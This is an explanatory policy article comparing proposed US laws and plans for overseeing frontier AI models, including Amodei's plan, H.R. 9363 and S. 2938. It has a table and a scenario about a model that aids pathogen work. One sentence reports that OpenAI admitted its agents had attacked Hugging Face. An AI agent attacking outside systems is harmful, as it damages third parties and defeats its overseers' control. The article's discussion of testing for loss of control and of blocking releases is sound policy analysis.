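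Under the plan that Parekh (2026) details in *AI*, developers would assess each frontier model when its training or internal use begins, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. These evaluators would have the same access as employees, as bank examiners do. The government could block a release or a training run if a model's safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities. Developers could not use a new model to help build its successor for 60 to 90 days.

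In Parekh's summary, the power to block would go to "a qualified agency", with no department named. This is a large omission because Defense has the money and skills but blacklisted Anthropic, Amodei's company, while CAISI has relationships with developers but very little money. Amodei does ask for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that the rules would impose fixed costs that large developers can absorb and would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. Anthropic would also benefit if its rivals had to slow down when it did.

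The strength of Sacks's objection depends on which models the law covers. If it applied only above a high threshold of capability, a startup adapting a small model would be exempt. The objection fits the Hawley bill better, because the bill counts anyone who substantially modifies a model above the threshold as a "developer". That could include an ordinary business adapting a large open-weight model. But exempting small models also has risks, since safety advocates point out that people can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

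Amodei replies to those who prefer voluntary action that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but according to Parekh they proposed no role for government in enforcing those limits.

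Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate", but agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

The plan was set out in an essay, and the closest proposal in Congress may be a House bill from July that would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

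### The designs side by side

| Design | Who can demand information | Who can stop a release | Who covers loss of control | What survives a new president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in law (H.R. 9363) | Nobody | Nobody | CAISI, in part | The center and its duties, for five years |
| Energy program (S. 2938) | Energy secretary | Nobody, once the developer has complied | Energy | The program, for seven years |
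| Assessors for the NSA's test | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing that the new president wants to cancel |
| New department (H.R. 10538) | Its secretary | Its secretary | Presumably its secretary | The department and the permits |
| White House coordinator | Nobody new | Nobody new | Whoever the president chooses | Whatever the new president keeps |
| Amodei's plan | Embedded evaluators; regulators | An unnamed agency | Government or licensed testers | The law, if Congress passes it |

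### One dangerous model under two bills

Suppose an American company has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. The model is mediocre at hacking, so the NSA's test does not cover it. But it can help a novice avoid the mistakes that usually ruin an attempt to grow a dangerous pathogen. The company suspects this but has not measured it. A competitor plans to launch a similar product in three weeks.

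Under H.R. 9363, a company can decline a CAISI test by saying it has no time. CAISI's staff would then first see the model when customers do. They could still test a closed model and urge the company to fix it, but it would be too late to fix an open-weight model because others could already have copied the weights. If the company agrees to a test and CAISI finds a danger, the director could warn the company and send an assessment to the National Security Council the same day. Officials there could contact the company, but the bill gives them no way to stop the launch.

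Under S. 2938, the company would have to cooperate with the Department of Energy's testers. It could refuse and pay the fine, which is at least $365 million for a year, because a leading developer might earn far more than that from the model. But the fine could be higher, and few companies would want to explain to a jury why they had refused a test for biological weapons. The testers would therefore probably find the danger and send the company a formal report recommending safeguards. The company would then have met its obligations and could ignore the recommendations and launch on time.

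The company makes the final decision under both bills, but under S. 2938 the government learns of the danger before launch even if the company doesn't want it to. Officials could then warn hospitals, or Commerce could restrict exports. Under H.R. 9363, officials learn of the danger before launch only if the company volunteers, and the bill's limit on using developers' information might keep Commerce from acting on some of what it learns.

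If the same model had needed only 5 × 10^25 operations, it would fall below Energy's threshold, which the secretary cannot change unless Congress passes a resolution approving the new definition. Biden's 2023 order had a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, but S. 2938 does not. CAISI's director could cover the model, because H.R. 9363 has the director define frontier systems by what they can do, though the company could still decline. Amodei's agency could block either version of the model, and so could the new department if its secretary defined "advanced" AI to include both.

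### The next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, according to Parekh. But Trump can veto it, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the veto threat will push Congress toward light rules that address the main concerns without slowing innovation.

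The threat of a veto is a serious problem for any plan that includes permits or a power to block training, because Trump ruled out mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409. Such a plan would need him to change his mind, a two-thirds majority in both chambers, or a different president in January 2029. H.R. 9363 has a much better chance because its committee approved it with no votes against it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
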